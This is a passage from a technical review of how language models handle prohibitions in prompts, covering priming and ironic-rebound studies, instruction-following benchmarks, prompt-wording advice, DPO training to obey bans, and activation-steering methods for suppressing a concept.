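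The figure for layer 27 is weaker evidence than it looks, because only the final matrix comes after that layer and the swap therefore reproduces the model's output without the ban. The timing in earlier layers is more informative. In failures, swaps at layers 20 to 23 produce most of the drop, while in successes a swap at any layer up to 25 restores at most 0.07. This suggests that the boost from naming the word reaches the final position several layers before most of the suppression does.

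The drop in the word's probability among failures also doesn't describe the typical failure, because sampling equally from every band gave extra weight to low-pressure failures, where the ban had raised the probability. Across the full set of prompts, 70% of failures were in the highest-pressure band, where the ban lowered the probability on average.

### Whether naming the word is to blame

If priming causes failures, signs of priming should be more common in failures than in successes. Rana tested two signs, a rise in the word's probability when the ban is added (P1 > P0) and greater attention to the forbidden word in the instruction than to "Do not". The last two columns of the table are calculated from Rana's counts.

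| Sign | Found in failures (%) | Found in successes (%) | Failure rate with the sign (%) | Failure rate without it (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ban raised the word's probability | 27 | 13 | 41 | 22 |
| More attention to the word than to "Do not" | 90 | 93 | 24 | 32 |

The attention pattern appears in nine out of ten failures, but it is slightly more common in successes. The model fails on 25% of all prompts and on 24% of those with the pattern, so the pattern is almost useless for predicting whether a ban will fail. A sign helps predict failure only to the extent that it appears more often in failures than in successes. The paper's first version did not make this comparison, and without it a reader might conclude that the pattern explains the failures.

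The failure rate was nearly twice as high when the ban raised the word's probability as when it did not. But only 27% of failures show such a rise. In another 40%, the ban lowered the probability by more than 0.1 and the model still produced the word. In the remaining 33%, the probability stayed the same or fell by 0.1 or less. In most failures, therefore, the ban suppressed the word too little or hardly at all.

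These shares are a crude measure because they count any rise in probability, however small. Running the same prompt in a different batch changed the probabilities by a median of 0.003, so some of the counted rises may be rounding noise. The shares could also be too low, because a word that starts at a probability of 0.99 has almost no room to rise.

A more basic problem is that P0 and P1 show only the net effect of the ban. Naming the word might raise its probability on every prompt, while the instruction usually lowers it by more. Work on prompts without a ban supports this possibility. In *Llama See, Llama Do*, Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) put unrelated text, in one condition just the random word "Promotion", before questions such as "What color are mangoes on the inside?" Across five models (GPT-2 XL and four versions of Llama), any word that had appeared in the prompt became more likely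 as an answer, even a random one. The researchers call this contextual entrainment.

The increase was often 10- to 100-fold, but the starting probabilities were between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000. A word that starts at 1 in 10,000 and becomes 100 times more likely still has only a 1% chance. This fits Rana's finding that models rarely produce forbidden words with low pressure. Niu and colleagues traced the effect to between 3% and 10% of the attention heads. When they switched those heads off, the model answered much as it did with no added text.

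Rana suggests not naming the forbidden word, but did not test other wordings. An instruction that leaves the word out would remove the boost the word gets from entrainment, but it might also suppress the word less, since the model would have to infer what to avoid.

### White bears and pink elephants

Several papers compare a model's use of a banned word to ironic rebound, a finding from psychology. Daniel Wegner and colleagues reported in 1987 that trying not to think of a white bear can make the thought more persistent. Wegner later proposed that people have to keep checking for the forbidden thought, which keeps it active.

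Showing that a ban backfires in this way requires comparing it with no ban. Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024) made this comparison with chatbots in *Suppressing Pink Elephants with Direct Principle Feedback*. In a typical example, the system prompt told a chatbot for British students not to bring up American universities, and the conversation then led towards them. GPT-4 judged whether the chatbot's reply mentioned the forbidden topic.

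Without a ban, every model mentioned the topic in 33% or 34% of replies. The ban cut this to 13% for GPT-4 and 25% for Llama 2 13B Chat. It made no difference for OpenHermes 13B, and for OpenHermes 7B the rate rose from 33% to 36%. That is the clearest case of a ban backfiring in these experiments, but the rise is slight and occurred in one small model from 2023. The judge also counted indirect mentions, so a reply that declined to discuss American universities could have counted as a violation.

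*Don't Think of the White Bear* (Mann, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest rebound but used a different comparison. The researchers gave nine open-weight models 5,000 prompts of the form "Write about animals on a farm. Do not mention sheep", followed by up to 1,024 tokens of distracting text, and measured the probability that the banned word would come next. Their baseline was the word's average probability after the longest distractors, because they reasoned that the ban has worn off by then.

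But by then the effect of having read the word "sheep" has worn off too. A positive score therefore shows only that "sheep" is more likely soon after the ban than many hundreds of tokens later, not that it is more likely than it would have been without the ban. Mann and colleagues also define a score that uses prompts with no ban, but the rebound figures they report use the long-distractor baseline.

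By their measure, the average rebound with a distractor on the same topic was 4.3 bits for Bloom-560M, 2.8 bits for Llama 3 8B Instruct and 0.1 bits for GPT-OSS-20B. Each bit doubles the probability, so 2.8 bits is about a sevenfold increase. They conclude that distractors on the same topic cause the most rebound and repetitive ones the least, though Bloom-560M rebounded slightly more with repetitive ones. Several of the nine models, including GPT-2 Small, were not trained to follow instructions, so there was little reason to expect them to obey a ban.

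The same study switched off attention heads in Llama 3 8B Instruct one at a time to see how each affected the forbidden word. About 27% of the heads made the word more likely, 30% made it less likely and the rest had little effect. Some 15 to 20 heads accounted for at least 80% of the total effect. The strongest suppressors were in layers 8 to 13 of 32, and the strongest amplifiers were in layers 12 to 17. This supports the idea that a ban promotes and suppresses the word at the same time. Both effects appeared earlier in the network than Rana found, perhaps because heads in the middle layers gather the information that the last layers turn into a prediction.

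### Active inside the model, absent from the text

A weaker form of the white-bear idea is that a forbidden concept stays active inside the model even when the ban works. Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, tested this with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to detect a concept from the model's activations. Their prompts for Llama 3.1 8B covered 17 concepts. Some requested the concept, some banned it by name, some banned it by description ("a large white mammal living in arctic regions"), and some left it out.

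Early in the model, with activations averaged over the whole text, the probes' average score was 0.16 when the concept was absent, 0.79 when the prompt banned it by name and 0.66 when the prompt banned the description. High scores for banned concepts are unsurprising here because the averaged text includes the forbidden word or its description. A true white-bear effect would require banned concepts to score higher than requested ones, which Ramnauth and Scassellati did not consistently find. In most comparisons, requested concepts scored highest, banned ones somewhat lower and absent ones far lower.

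Such traces may not affect the predictions of newer models. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) asked several of Anthropic's Claude models to write out a sentence while thinking, or not thinking, about an unrelated word such as "aquariums". In every model, the activations matched the word's vector more closely when the prompt said "think about" than when it said "don't think about". In most models, the activations under "don't think about" still matched the word's vector more closely than they matched those of unrelated words. This trace lasted to the final layer in the older Claude 3 models, but in newer ones such as Claude Opus 4.1 it had faded by then and could have had almost no effect on the text.

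Ramnauth and Scassellati argue that the trace does affect the text. They report that bans cut explicit mentions to zero, but that the outputs were still slightly closer in meaning to the forbidden concept than outputs from prompts that didn't mention it. Both findings are weaker than they appear. No explicit mentions remained because the researchers removed every output that broke the ban, leaving 375 of 408. If all 33 removed outputs contained the concept, the violation rate was about 8%, only slightly lower than the 10% of outputs that mentioned it without a ban.

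The outputs' average similarity in meaning to the concept was 0.284 when the prompt banned it, 0.275 when the prompt didn't mention it and 0.395 when the prompt asked for it. Banning something unrelated, such as flowers, gave 0.299. Outputs were therefore closer to the concept when the ban was on something else, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that banning a concept pulls the text towards it. However, this comparison is also less clear because removing the outputs that violated the ban would have lowered the 0.284 figure.

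*Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives better evidence that something hidden can steer a text. The researchers gave a model a question and its answer and had it write reasoning that leads from one to the other, as training material for other models. Some prompts also told the model not to reveal the answer until the end. They scored the reasoning on two measures, where higher scores mean more dependence on the answer. The instruction lowered the score for overlap with the answer's own words from 41.9 to 40.2. But it raised the score for how much seeing the answer reduces the model's uncertainty about each next token from 47.5 to 52.5. With a more threatening version of the instruction, this second score was 52.7.

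Peng and colleagues explain this as an ironic process, in which the model has to keep track of the answer in order to hide it. They did not test that mechanism directly, and their instruction is unusual because the model must hold the answer back and then state it. The model can therefore be expected to write towards the answer throughout. The same reasoning does not apply when a prompt bans a competitor's name entirely.

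### When the model can say it another way

Rana's results come from one small model released in 2024. It is unknown whether the same late-layer pattern appears in larger models or in models that reason before they answer. The one-word format limits how far the results apply at least as much, because most real bans leave the model many other things to say.

The party game Taboo is a good test of this. A player has to describe a target word without using five forbidden words, which are usually the most obvious ones to use. For *Don't Say It!*, Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026) transcribed 194 cards from the Italian edition and asked two open-weight models for descriptions of up to 30 words. One prompt gave only the target word. Another also listed the forbidden words and banned them, along with any word from the same root.

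Adding the list raised the share of descriptions that followed the rules from 34.0% to 91.2% for Gemma 3 4B, and from 24.7% to 72.2% for GPT-OSS-20B with its reasoning switched off. Naming five tempting words may well have caused some priming, but the instruction outweighed it by a wide margin in both models.

Reasoning helped further. When GPT-OSS-20B could reason before answering, 97.4% of its descriptions followed the rules, and none used a forbidden word exactly as listed. The remaining violations were words that shared a root with a forbidden word, which the prompt had also banned without listing them individually.

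## Prohibitions in real prompts, and attempts to make them hold

Most bans in real prompts are side conditions on another task. *Prompts in the Wild* (2026) studied prompts that developers had written into their software and found at least one negative instruction in roughly 31% of them. Such instructions made up 7% of all instructions and were the main purpose of the prompt in 0.5% of cases. Developers use them to limit habits such as wordiness and making up facts. A model can usually obey such a ban and still do the task well, which was not possible in Rana's one-word tests.

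### Forbidden words on recent benchmarks

*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) tested 15 models on short writing tasks with 1 to 12 rules each. The rules came from 36 types, and a program checked whether each rule was followed. The newest models were GPT-5.5 and Claude 4.7 Opus. The table also gives older results for GPT-4o from *When Instructions Multiply* (2025).

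| Rule | 15 models, rule on its own (%) | 15 models, average over 1 to 12 rules (%) | GPT-4o, rule on its own (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Include certain words | 98 | 80 | 98 |
| Leave out a certain word | 98 | 90 | 95 |
| Use no digits | 99 | 83 | not tested |
| Use no commas | not tested | not tested | 100 |
| Leave out a certain letter | 47 | 51 | not tested |

Models follow a ban on a word about as often as a requirement to include one when either is the only rule, and they follow the ban more reliably when other rules are added. But the requirement may be harder to meet, since Vasileva's example lists three words and a reply can fail by omitting any one of them. A pass rate also doesn't show how likely the model was to use the forbidden word in the first place. A model writing about renewable energy, for example, would probably not use "giraffe" anyway. The Taboo experiment by Candussio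 and colleagues is more informative because it also measured how often the models avoided the forbidden words without a ban.

The letter ban is the exception in the table. Vasileva chose letters that rank 5th to 15th in frequency in English, which are hard to avoid for more than a few words. Of the genuine violations, 71% came in the first fifth of the text. The difficulty of a ban seems to depend more on how often the model would otherwise produce the forbidden item than on the ban being negative, as Rana found with semantic pressure.

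### Habits that outlast an instruction

Some models use em dashes so freely that readers treat them as a sign of machine-written text. For *The Last Fingerprint* (2026), Freeburg asked four models for essays of about 1,000 words under three conditions. One prompt had no ban, another banned markdown (the symbols that produce headings, bold text and lists), and a third banned both markdown and em dashes. The table shows em dashes per 1,000 words.

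| Prompt | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V3 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ban | 0.75 | 8.46 | 8.66 | 11.51 |
| Markdown banned | 0.15 | 0.19 | 4.75 | 8.20 |
| Markdown and em dashes banned | 0 | 0 | 1.57 | 3.86 |

The full ban cut GPT-4.1's em dash rate by two-thirds, but still left about four in a 1,000-word essay. If they fell at random, only about 2% of such essays would contain none, so adherence would be close to zero despite the large reduction. Without a ban, Claude Opus 4.6 used em dashes at almost the same rate as DeepSeek V3, but it used none when the prompt banned them. Markdown also disappeared from all four models' essays when the prompt banned it.

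ChatGPT had a habit of this sort. Its use of "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, according to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026). OpenAI eventually traced the increase to training for an optional "Nerdy" personality, which had rewarded metaphors about creatures. That personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins.

GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. Employees testing it in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, noticed the same metaphors, so the company added a ban to the developer prompt. The ban covers goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, according to Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’*. OpenAI's account gives no figures for how well the ban worked. The company treated it as a stopgap, and for the longer term removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data.

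### Many rules at once

If failures are independent, a model that follows each rule 95% of the time will follow twelve rules together only 54% of the time (0.95^12). Vasileva found a broadly similar drop as rules were added. GPT-5.5 followed every rule in more than half of its replies until there were seven rules. Claude 4.7 Opus fell below half at six rules, and 12 of the 15 models did so at three or fewer.

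With eight rules, the models passed each rule 41% of the time on average and all eight 5.7% of the time. Vasileva concludes that failures are nearly independent, but eight independent rules at 41% each would all hold less than 0.1% of the time, so pass rates must differ widely between models and between rules. Bans on specific words were among the rules followed most often, at 87% even with eight or more rules in the prompt. When a developer adds one more banned word to a long list of rules, the main risk is that the model will break one of the other rules.

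Rules that apply to the same request can interfere with each other more than their number suggests. This matters most for banned topics, which organisations often set as policy. In *Compass*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2026) give the example of a company chatbot that should refuse to criticise the company, although a general-purpose chatbot might comply. In *Beyond Single-Policy*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) wrote policies for 30 invented companies and tested what happens when several apply at once. If a customer with diabetes asks about lunch options, one policy may allow product descriptions while another forbids personal medical advice, so the chatbot has to describe the products without giving the advice.

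Five models made errors on 2% to 4% of requests that involved a single policy. When requests combined the same policies, usually two or three at a time, the error rate rose to between 16% and 49%. If the models had failed on each policy independently, the rate would have been only about 6% to 10%. Longer requests had hardly more errors than shorter ones, so length does not explain the difference. These figures overstate how often the bans failed, because Liu and colleagues also counted replies that left out something the customer should have received.

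Of 1,000 cases that the researchers labelled from deployed chatbots, 47.6% involved more than one policy, and the error rate in those was about three times as high as in the rest. The researchers also asked each of three municipal chatbots 30 questions written to be difficult, and 44 of the 90 answers were wrong. Residents asking ordinary questions would probably see fewer errors.

### Long conversations

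*Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) is the most detailed study of how well models obey bans over a conversation. A model investigated a simulated software fault and, at its second turn, read a policy file with eight rules. At a turn between 5 and 25, the user asked for a detailed report, and a program checked the report against the rules. Gamage ran 30 conversations at each length. The table shows adherence for Mistral Large 3.

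| Rule | Turn 5 (%) | Turn 16 (%) | Turn 25 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Include the incident number | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| No bullet points | 73 | 33 | 20 |
| No code blocks | 100 | 77 | 53 |
| No markdown headers | 100 | 93 | 87 |
| No first person | 100 | 100 | 97 |
| No "however" | 100 | 97 | 100 |

Gamage's conclusion that prohibitions decay over a conversation while requirements persist is too general. Compliance fell steeply for two formatting rules that go against the usual style of a technical report, but it barely changed for the bans on a word and on the first person. Requirements did not always persist either. Qwen 3.5 ended its report with a required tag in only 47% of conversations at turn 5 and 33% at turn 25. Gemma 4 31B followed every rule almost perfectly at every conversation length.

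Gamage attributes the failures to the policy file getting a smaller share of the model's attention as text accumulates. In a regression across the models, failures rose with the number of tokens in the conversation but not with the number of turns. However, length alone does not explain the failures. In some conversations, Gamage added about 10,000 tokens of descriptions of cloud-computing tools, which generally made violations more common. Replacing these with slightly longer neutral descriptions removed 62% of the increase in Gemini 2.5 Flash and all of it in Llama 3.3 70B.

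Gamage acknowledges another possible explanation, that the model imitates its earlier replies. Every reply that contains the incident number gives the model an example to copy in the next one. A reply without bullet points gives no such visible example, but after a single violation the model has bullet points to copy from then on. Telling the two explanations apart would require long conversations in which all the earlier replies obey the rules, and Gamage leaves that experiment to future work.

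### Pressure from the rest of the prompt

A ban can also conflict with other text in the prompt. *HireWatch* (2026) tested whether 18 models complied with US employment law when the prompt put them under organisational pressure. Instructions to obey the law significantly reduced violations at every level of pressure. A strongly worded instruction cut Gemini 2.5 Pro's violation rate from 36.9% to 1.2%, while several Claude models stayed near zero with or without one. When the prompt contained only job details and no pressure, the instructions improved the median model's compliance by less than 0.3 percentage points.

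The instructions were therefore most useful when something in the prompt conflicted with them. This does not cleanly test whether a ban holds when a user contradicts it, a condition in which steering vectors have outperformed prompts.

Vasileva tested models on 444 prompts whose rules no reply could fully satisfy. Some banned the letter "e" but required a word such as "telephone". The models included the required word in 73% of cases and never avoided the letter. When a ban on digits conflicted with a rule about the sum of the numbers in the text, they obeyed the ban in 91% of cases and never met the other rule. In both cases, the models favoured the rule they more often satisfied on its own, whether it was a ban or a requirement.

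### "Say what to do instead"

The best-known advice on this problem is to replace a ban with a positive instruction. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, which covers models up to Claude Fable 5.2, recommends asking for flowing prose paragraphs instead of writing "Do not use markdown in your response". It also recommends giving a reason. Its improved version of "NEVER use ellipses" explains that a text-to-speech engine will read the response aloud and won't know how to pronounce them. That version still contains the ban, and a longer sample prompt on the same page uses both "DO NOT" and "NEVER". The page gives no test results for either recommendation.

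Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, ran the closest thing to a controlled test. They stated the same requirement in different ways and kept the task, the model and the checking program fixed. One requirement was an exact number of words, and these are the results for 11 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8:

| Wording, with eight words as the example | Adherence (%) |
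|---|---|
| Answer using exactly eight words | 49.5 |
| Do not use more or fewer than eight words | 39.0 |
| Avoid using any number of words other than eight | 28.9 |
| Do not fail to answer using exactly eight words | 50.1 |

The middle two rows support the advice, but the prompt in the last row does as well as the positive version despite its double negative. That prompt also contains the phrase "using exactly eight words", so stating the target directly may matter more than avoiding "not". A follow-up with nine models supports this. Adherence was 54.9% with the original positive wording but 36.7% with a positive sentence that put the number at the end, close to the 33.8% with the "avoid" version.

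In another test, the reply had to contain a keyword exactly once. Across six models, adherence fell from 77.4% with positive wording to 55.3% with "do not" and 44.3% with "avoid". Most of the failures under "avoid" left the keyword out altogether, as if the instruction had banned the word. Adherence fell most for GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 mini and models from DeepSeek and Mistral, and hardly changed for two Claude models. In a test that required data in a strict format, however, adherence was higher with "avoid" (20.6%) than with positive wording (13.1%).

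All of these are requirements that Zhan and colleagues rephrased as negatives. An actual ban, such as "do not mention our competitor", has no short positive equivalent, because any reply that leaves out the competitor is acceptable. The advice is well supported for requirements that can be stated directly in positive terms, such as length and some formats, but largely untested for forbidden words or topics.

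A developer can keep the ban and add an alternative. *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026) studied cases where a model played a person with a given attitude to risk and the persona also affected its answers to unrelated questions. Instructions that specified where the persona applied and what to do elsewhere contained this influence in more cases than instructions that only prohibited it. An instruction succeeded if it removed at least 70% of the unwanted influence and kept at least 60% of the intended effect, so making the model ignore the persona did not count as success.

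Gamage's policy file shows that offering an alternative is not always enough to make a prohibition work. Its list rule, "Use numbered lists only; never bullet points", failed most often. The ban on the first person also offered a substitute, "this agent", and was obeyed.

### Other ways of changing the prompt

Because mentioning a word can prime it, some developers describe the forbidden subject without naming it. Ramnauth and Scassellati found no advantage in describing a concept over naming it. Compared with prompts that never raised the concept, a ban by description moved the output's meaning towards the concept by 0.012 on their similarity scale, and a ban by name by 0.009. They excluded outputs that violated the ban outright, so the experiment can't show which version produces fewer violations. Naming the target clearly helped with em dashes. GPT-4.1 produced more than twice as many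 under the general ban on markdown as under the explicit ban. But an em dash is ordinary punctuation, so a ban on markdown arguably doesn't cover it.

For long conversations, Gamage recommends repeating the rule at least every seven turns for Qwen 3.5 and every ten for Mistral Large 3. The paper's abstract states that repetition restores compliance, but the paper reports no experiment in which the rule was repeated. The intervals come from the point at which adherence to the bullet-point rule fell below 50%. Anthropic also suggests putting reminders into the user's turn in very long conversations, but it gives no figures, nor any comparison to support its tip about giving a reason.

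Evidence is mixed on whether a rule's position in the prompt matters. Vasileva shuffled the order of the rules in every prompt and found almost no relationship between a rule's position and its success, with an average correlation of 0.029. An earlier study by Zeng and colleagues, which Vasileva cites, reported that order could change performance by up to 25%. Vasileva's prompts were short, so they provide little evidence about rules thousands of tokens away from the reply. Another option is to increase the model's attention to the instruction directly, but this requires access to the model's internals.

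Vasileva also tested three ways of using more computation on each reply. Asking for a plan before the answer made no consistent difference. Asking the model to check and revise its answer raised the share of replies that satisfied every rule by 11.5 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 3.7 points for GPT-5.5, but not at all for Claude 4.7 Opus. Generating five replies and keeping any that passed helped more, raising the share by up to 22 to 24 points in three other models. The gain would have been 51 to 54 points if the five attempts had been independent, so a model that fails on a prompt once is likely to fail on it again.

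### Training models to obey bans

If changes to the prompt are not enough, a developer with access to the weights can train the model to obey such instructions better. Castricato and colleagues proposed a method for this in 2024 called Direct Principle Feedback. It simplifies Constitutional AI, a training method in which a model criticises and revises its own replies according to written principles, and then ranks replies to show which kind to prefer. Direct Principle Feedback skips the ranking:

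1. Take a conversation that leads towards a forbidden subject, along with an instruction to avoid it and discuss a specified alternative.
2. Start from a reply that breaks the rule.
3. Have a model criticise that reply and rewrite it to follow the rule.
4. Treat the rewrite as the preferred reply and the original as the rejected one.
5. Train on many such pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO).

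DPO compares the model in training with a frozen copy of itself from before training. For a preferred reply a and a rejected reply b, with P for the current model's probabilities and P_old for the frozen copy's, the quantity that training reduces is:

loss = −log σ(β · [log(P(a)/P_old(a)) − log(P(b)/P_old(b))])

At the start, the two models are identical, so the bracket is 0 and the loss is 0.69. If training makes the rewrite twice as probable and the original half as probable, the bracket rises to 1.39. The loss then falls to 0.63 if β, a constant that sets how strongly the bracket counts, is 0.1. Since the two replies answer the same conversation and differ mainly in whether they obey the rule, the model learns from that difference. The forbidden subject has to vary between conversations, or the model would just learn never to mention one particular thing.

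After this training, a Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters did clearly better than Llama 2 13B Chat on the researchers' test and about as well as GPT-4, which still broke the ban in some replies.

Later work has often replaced the written critique with a program. The model generates several replies, the program checks each one against the rules, and reinforcement learning makes replies that pass more likely. This method suits bans on particular words because a string search can detect them. But an empty reply would also pass, so training must reward useful answers too. The model may also learn to follow only the rules in the training set. According to Vasileva, a 2025 paper by Pyatkin and colleagues showed that models had overfitted to the 25 rule types in IFEval, the standard benchmark, and proposed this kind of training to help them follow unfamiliar rules.

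Training can also change behaviour outside the situations it was meant for. OpenAI had rewarded creature metaphors only when the prompt set the "Nerdy" personality, but as they became more common with that prompt, they increased by nearly the same proportion without it. Similarly, a model trained to keep a word out of one product may start to avoid it in others where nobody has banned it.

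## How activation steering works and how it is used to forbid

Unlike training, activation steering leaves the model's weights unchanged, so a developer can switch a ban on for one request and off for the next.

### Building a steering vector

Early work searched for each steering vector by gradient descent, which adjusts numbers step by step to reduce an error. In *Activation Addition* (2023), Turner, Thiergart and colleagues computed the vector by subtraction instead. They ran GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, on the prompts "Love" and "Hate", recorded the activations at one layer and subtracted the "Hate" activations from the "Love" activations. When they added a multiple of the difference to the activations for "I hate you because", the model continued "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever".

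Another of their vectors came from the word "weddings" and a blank prompt. On one test prompt about talking to a friend, it raised the share of completions with a wedding-related word from about 2% to over 90%. Subtracting "I hate talking about weddings" from "I love talking about weddings" also steered the model towards weddings, even though both prompts mention them, so the vector captures more than the presence of a word.

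A single pair of prompts also picks up whatever else happens to distinguish them. Contrastive Activation Addition, a successor by Rimsky and colleagues, therefore averages over many pairs. The result is a difference-in-means vector, which *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes as a widely used choice. For N pairs of prompts, with h⁺ for the residual stream when the concept is present and h⁻ when it is absent:

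v = (1/N) Σ (h⁺ − h⁻)

Dividing v by its own length gives a direction u of length 1.

Suppose the residual stream had only two numbers. Two prompts with the concept give (2, 2) and (4, 0), and the matching prompts without it give (0, 2) and (0, 0). The differences are (2, 0) and (4, 0), so their mean v is (3, 0) and the unit vector u is (1, 0). The second number varies between pairs but is the same within each pair, so subtraction cancels it. Real residual streams have thousands of numbers, and the cancellation is never exact.

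*Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) tests five standard methods for building vectors, one of which averages activations over examples with the concept and subtracts nothing. Vectors can also be trained, as Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) did in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, using 72 pairs of replies for each vector, one reply with a concept and one without. Training takes more computation than averaging, but it optimises the vector's effect on the output. A difference-in-means vector only describes how activations differ between two sets of prompts, and the later layers may not use that direction even if it separates the sets well.

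### Layer, position and strength

The developer then has to choose where to add the vector. The wedding vector worked at the first of GPT-2 XL's 48 layers, worked best at about the sixth and became less effective after that. *Steering Awareness* (2025) adds its vectors about two-thirds of the way through the model. No layer is best for everything, so researchers usually try several. *Where Steering Signals Come From* tries combinations of source layer, intervention layer and strength and reports the best accuracy for each type of vector. Those results show what steering can achieve, but a developer who fixes the settings in advance will probably get lower accuracy.

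The effect of steering also depends on which token positions are edited. Activation Addition edits activations while the model reads the prompt, whereas many later methods repeat the edit for every generated token. In *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) asked Llama 3.1 8B to repeat the sentence "It is snowing" while they steered it towards the past tense. Adding the vector just before the verb gave "It was snowing", but adding it at every generated token gave a sentence that began "It was a day". They examined only a handful of sentences this closely, but the example shows how a vector that works at one position can make the model stray from the requested sentence when it is added at every token.

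Steering strengths from different papers are hard to compare because some researchers scale their vectors to a standard length and others keep the length that the subtraction produces. The strength needed also depends on the model. Klerings and colleagues needed strengths of 5 to 25 for Llama but 100 to 250 for Qwen 2.5 7B, which has larger activations. Developers also can't find the best strength for suppressing a concept by flipping the sign of the best strength for adding it. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) trains the vector and its strength together to add a concept, and notes that suppression would require separate strengths.

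### Four ways to remove a concept

A positive strength pushes the text towards the concept. To forbid the concept, a developer can edit the activation in at least four ways. All except subtraction depend on h·u, the component of the activation h along the direction u.

- Subtraction adds a negative multiple of the direction, whatever the activation contains.
- Directional ablation, which Arditi and colleagues proposed in 2024, removes the component along the direction and leaves the rest.
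- Positive-only ablation removes that component only when it is above zero.
- The last edit sets the component to a target value t, such as its average in text without the concept.

The table shows each edit with u = (1, 0). In the example above, (3, 1) is the average activation with the concept and (0, 1) is the average without it. The activation (−2, 1) is on the opposite side of (0, 1) from (3, 1) and comes from text even less related to the concept than usual.

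| Edit | Formula for the new activation | h = (3, 1) | h = (0, 1) | h = (−2, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtraction, strength α = −5 | h + αu | (−2, 1) | (−5, 1) | (−7, 1) |
| Directional ablation | h − (h·u)u | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Positive-only ablation | h − max(0, h·u)u | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (−2, 1) |
| Target value t = −1 | h + (t − h·u)u | (−1, 1) | (−1, 1) | (−1, 1) |

Subtraction turns (3, 1) into (−2, 1), which overshoots the normal value of 0. It also turns (0, 1) into (−5, 1), although that activation contained nothing to remove. The later layers receive a value that may have been rare or absent in training, and their response may have nothing to do with the concept. A strength of −3 would correct the first activation exactly but would still turn the second into (−3, 1), so no constant suits both. Most text doesn't contain the forbidden concept, so most of the edits from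 a constant subtraction are unnecessary.

Ablation leaves (0, 1) unchanged. In a real model, the average component in ordinary text is rarely exactly zero, so ablation slightly affects ordinary text too. Setting the component to that average avoids a systematic shift but erases the normal variation around it. Full ablation also raises a component of −2 to 0, which moves the activation towards the forbidden concept. Positive-only ablation avoids this. Wu and colleagues use it while training their vectors but suppress concepts in the finished system with negative strengths.

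People still use subtraction partly because going past the normal value actively discourages the concept. Ablation only removes what is in the residual stream at that point, and later layers can add it back, so researchers often ablate in many places. *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (2026) applies its version of ablation at every token position and in every layer.

*The Assistant Axis* (2026) uses a related edit to stop chat models from drifting out of their usual character. The edit sets a minimum for the activation's component along an "assistant" direction and changes the activation only when the component is below that minimum. Positive-only ablation instead sets a maximum of zero. The minimum had a useful effect only when the researchers applied it at several layers at once.

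Klerings and colleagues compared subtraction with ablation. They changed a sentence's tense, or its aspect (whether the action is complete or still going on), by adding a vector for the new form, and in some runs they also removed the old form. Subtracting a full vector for the old form made steering less successful than adding the new form alone, by 4% on average for Llama and 12.5% for Qwen. It also caused more unwanted changes to the other grammatical property. Ablation, which removes only the component along the old form's direction, mostly avoided both problems. The old form was normally present in these sentences, so the harm probably came from subtracting too much of it. The experiment didn't test what subtraction does to text that never contained the concept.

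### Keeping activations in their normal range

Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations*, argue that a constant shift can push activations outside the range the model met in training. Their alternative, Linear-AcT, treats each number a in the activations separately. It fits a straight line that maps the values seen with the concept onto the values seen without it, and a strength λ between 0 and 1 sets how far to move along the way:

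T(a) = ωa + β

a′ = (1 − λ)a + λT(a)

Suppose one number ranges from 1 to 5 with the concept and from −1 to 1 without it. Subtracting the difference in averages, 3, gives a range from −2 to 2, which is too wide. Multiplying by ω = 0.5 and adding β = −1.5 gives exactly −1 to 1. When used to remove a concept, Linear-AcT also changes only values within the range seen with the concept, so it would leave a value of 0 unchanged in this example.

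The evidence that the fitted line helps is mixed. Rodríguez and colleagues tested Gemma 2 2B on 1,000 prompts that tend to draw out toxic text. Linear-AcT cut the share of continuations that a classifier rated toxic from 4.17% to 0.56% and raised perplexity on Wikipedia text by 0.81. A simpler version, which fixes ω at 1 and so shifts every value it edits by the same amount, cut the toxic share to 0.54% and raised perplexity by 0.23. On Llama 3 8B, the two versions were nearly equal. The simpler version avoids the large overshoot in the example with a strength of −5 because its shift is exactly the difference in averages. In this test, choosing the right size of shift seems to have mattered more than matching the spread.

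Rodríguez and colleagues also tested bans on image generators, which often draw an object that the prompt says to leave out. They tried to remove a pink elephant, a white bear and a gorilla from images made by SDXL and FLUX. The prompts described an ordinary scene and added a phrase such as "without a pink elephant". In a picture of a plate of food, a prominent pink elephant gradually disappeared as λ rose from 0 to 1. Linear-AcT removed the objects more effectively than an earlier steering method, which needed strengths so high that the pictures lost their other content. The test shows that steering can correct a failed negation, but it doesn't show how well steering enforces bans in text, because these generators are not chat models.

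### Steering a chat model away from a word

Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2025) ran the most relevant experiment on text in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*. They tested four small chat models (Phi-3 Mini, Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B) on rules from IFEval about format, length and particular words. To build a vector for a rule, they wrote each request with and without it, such as "List some facts about Lionel Messi" with and without a demand for valid JSON. They averaged the differences in activations at the last token of the prompt, then added the resulting vector at one layer and at all token positions.

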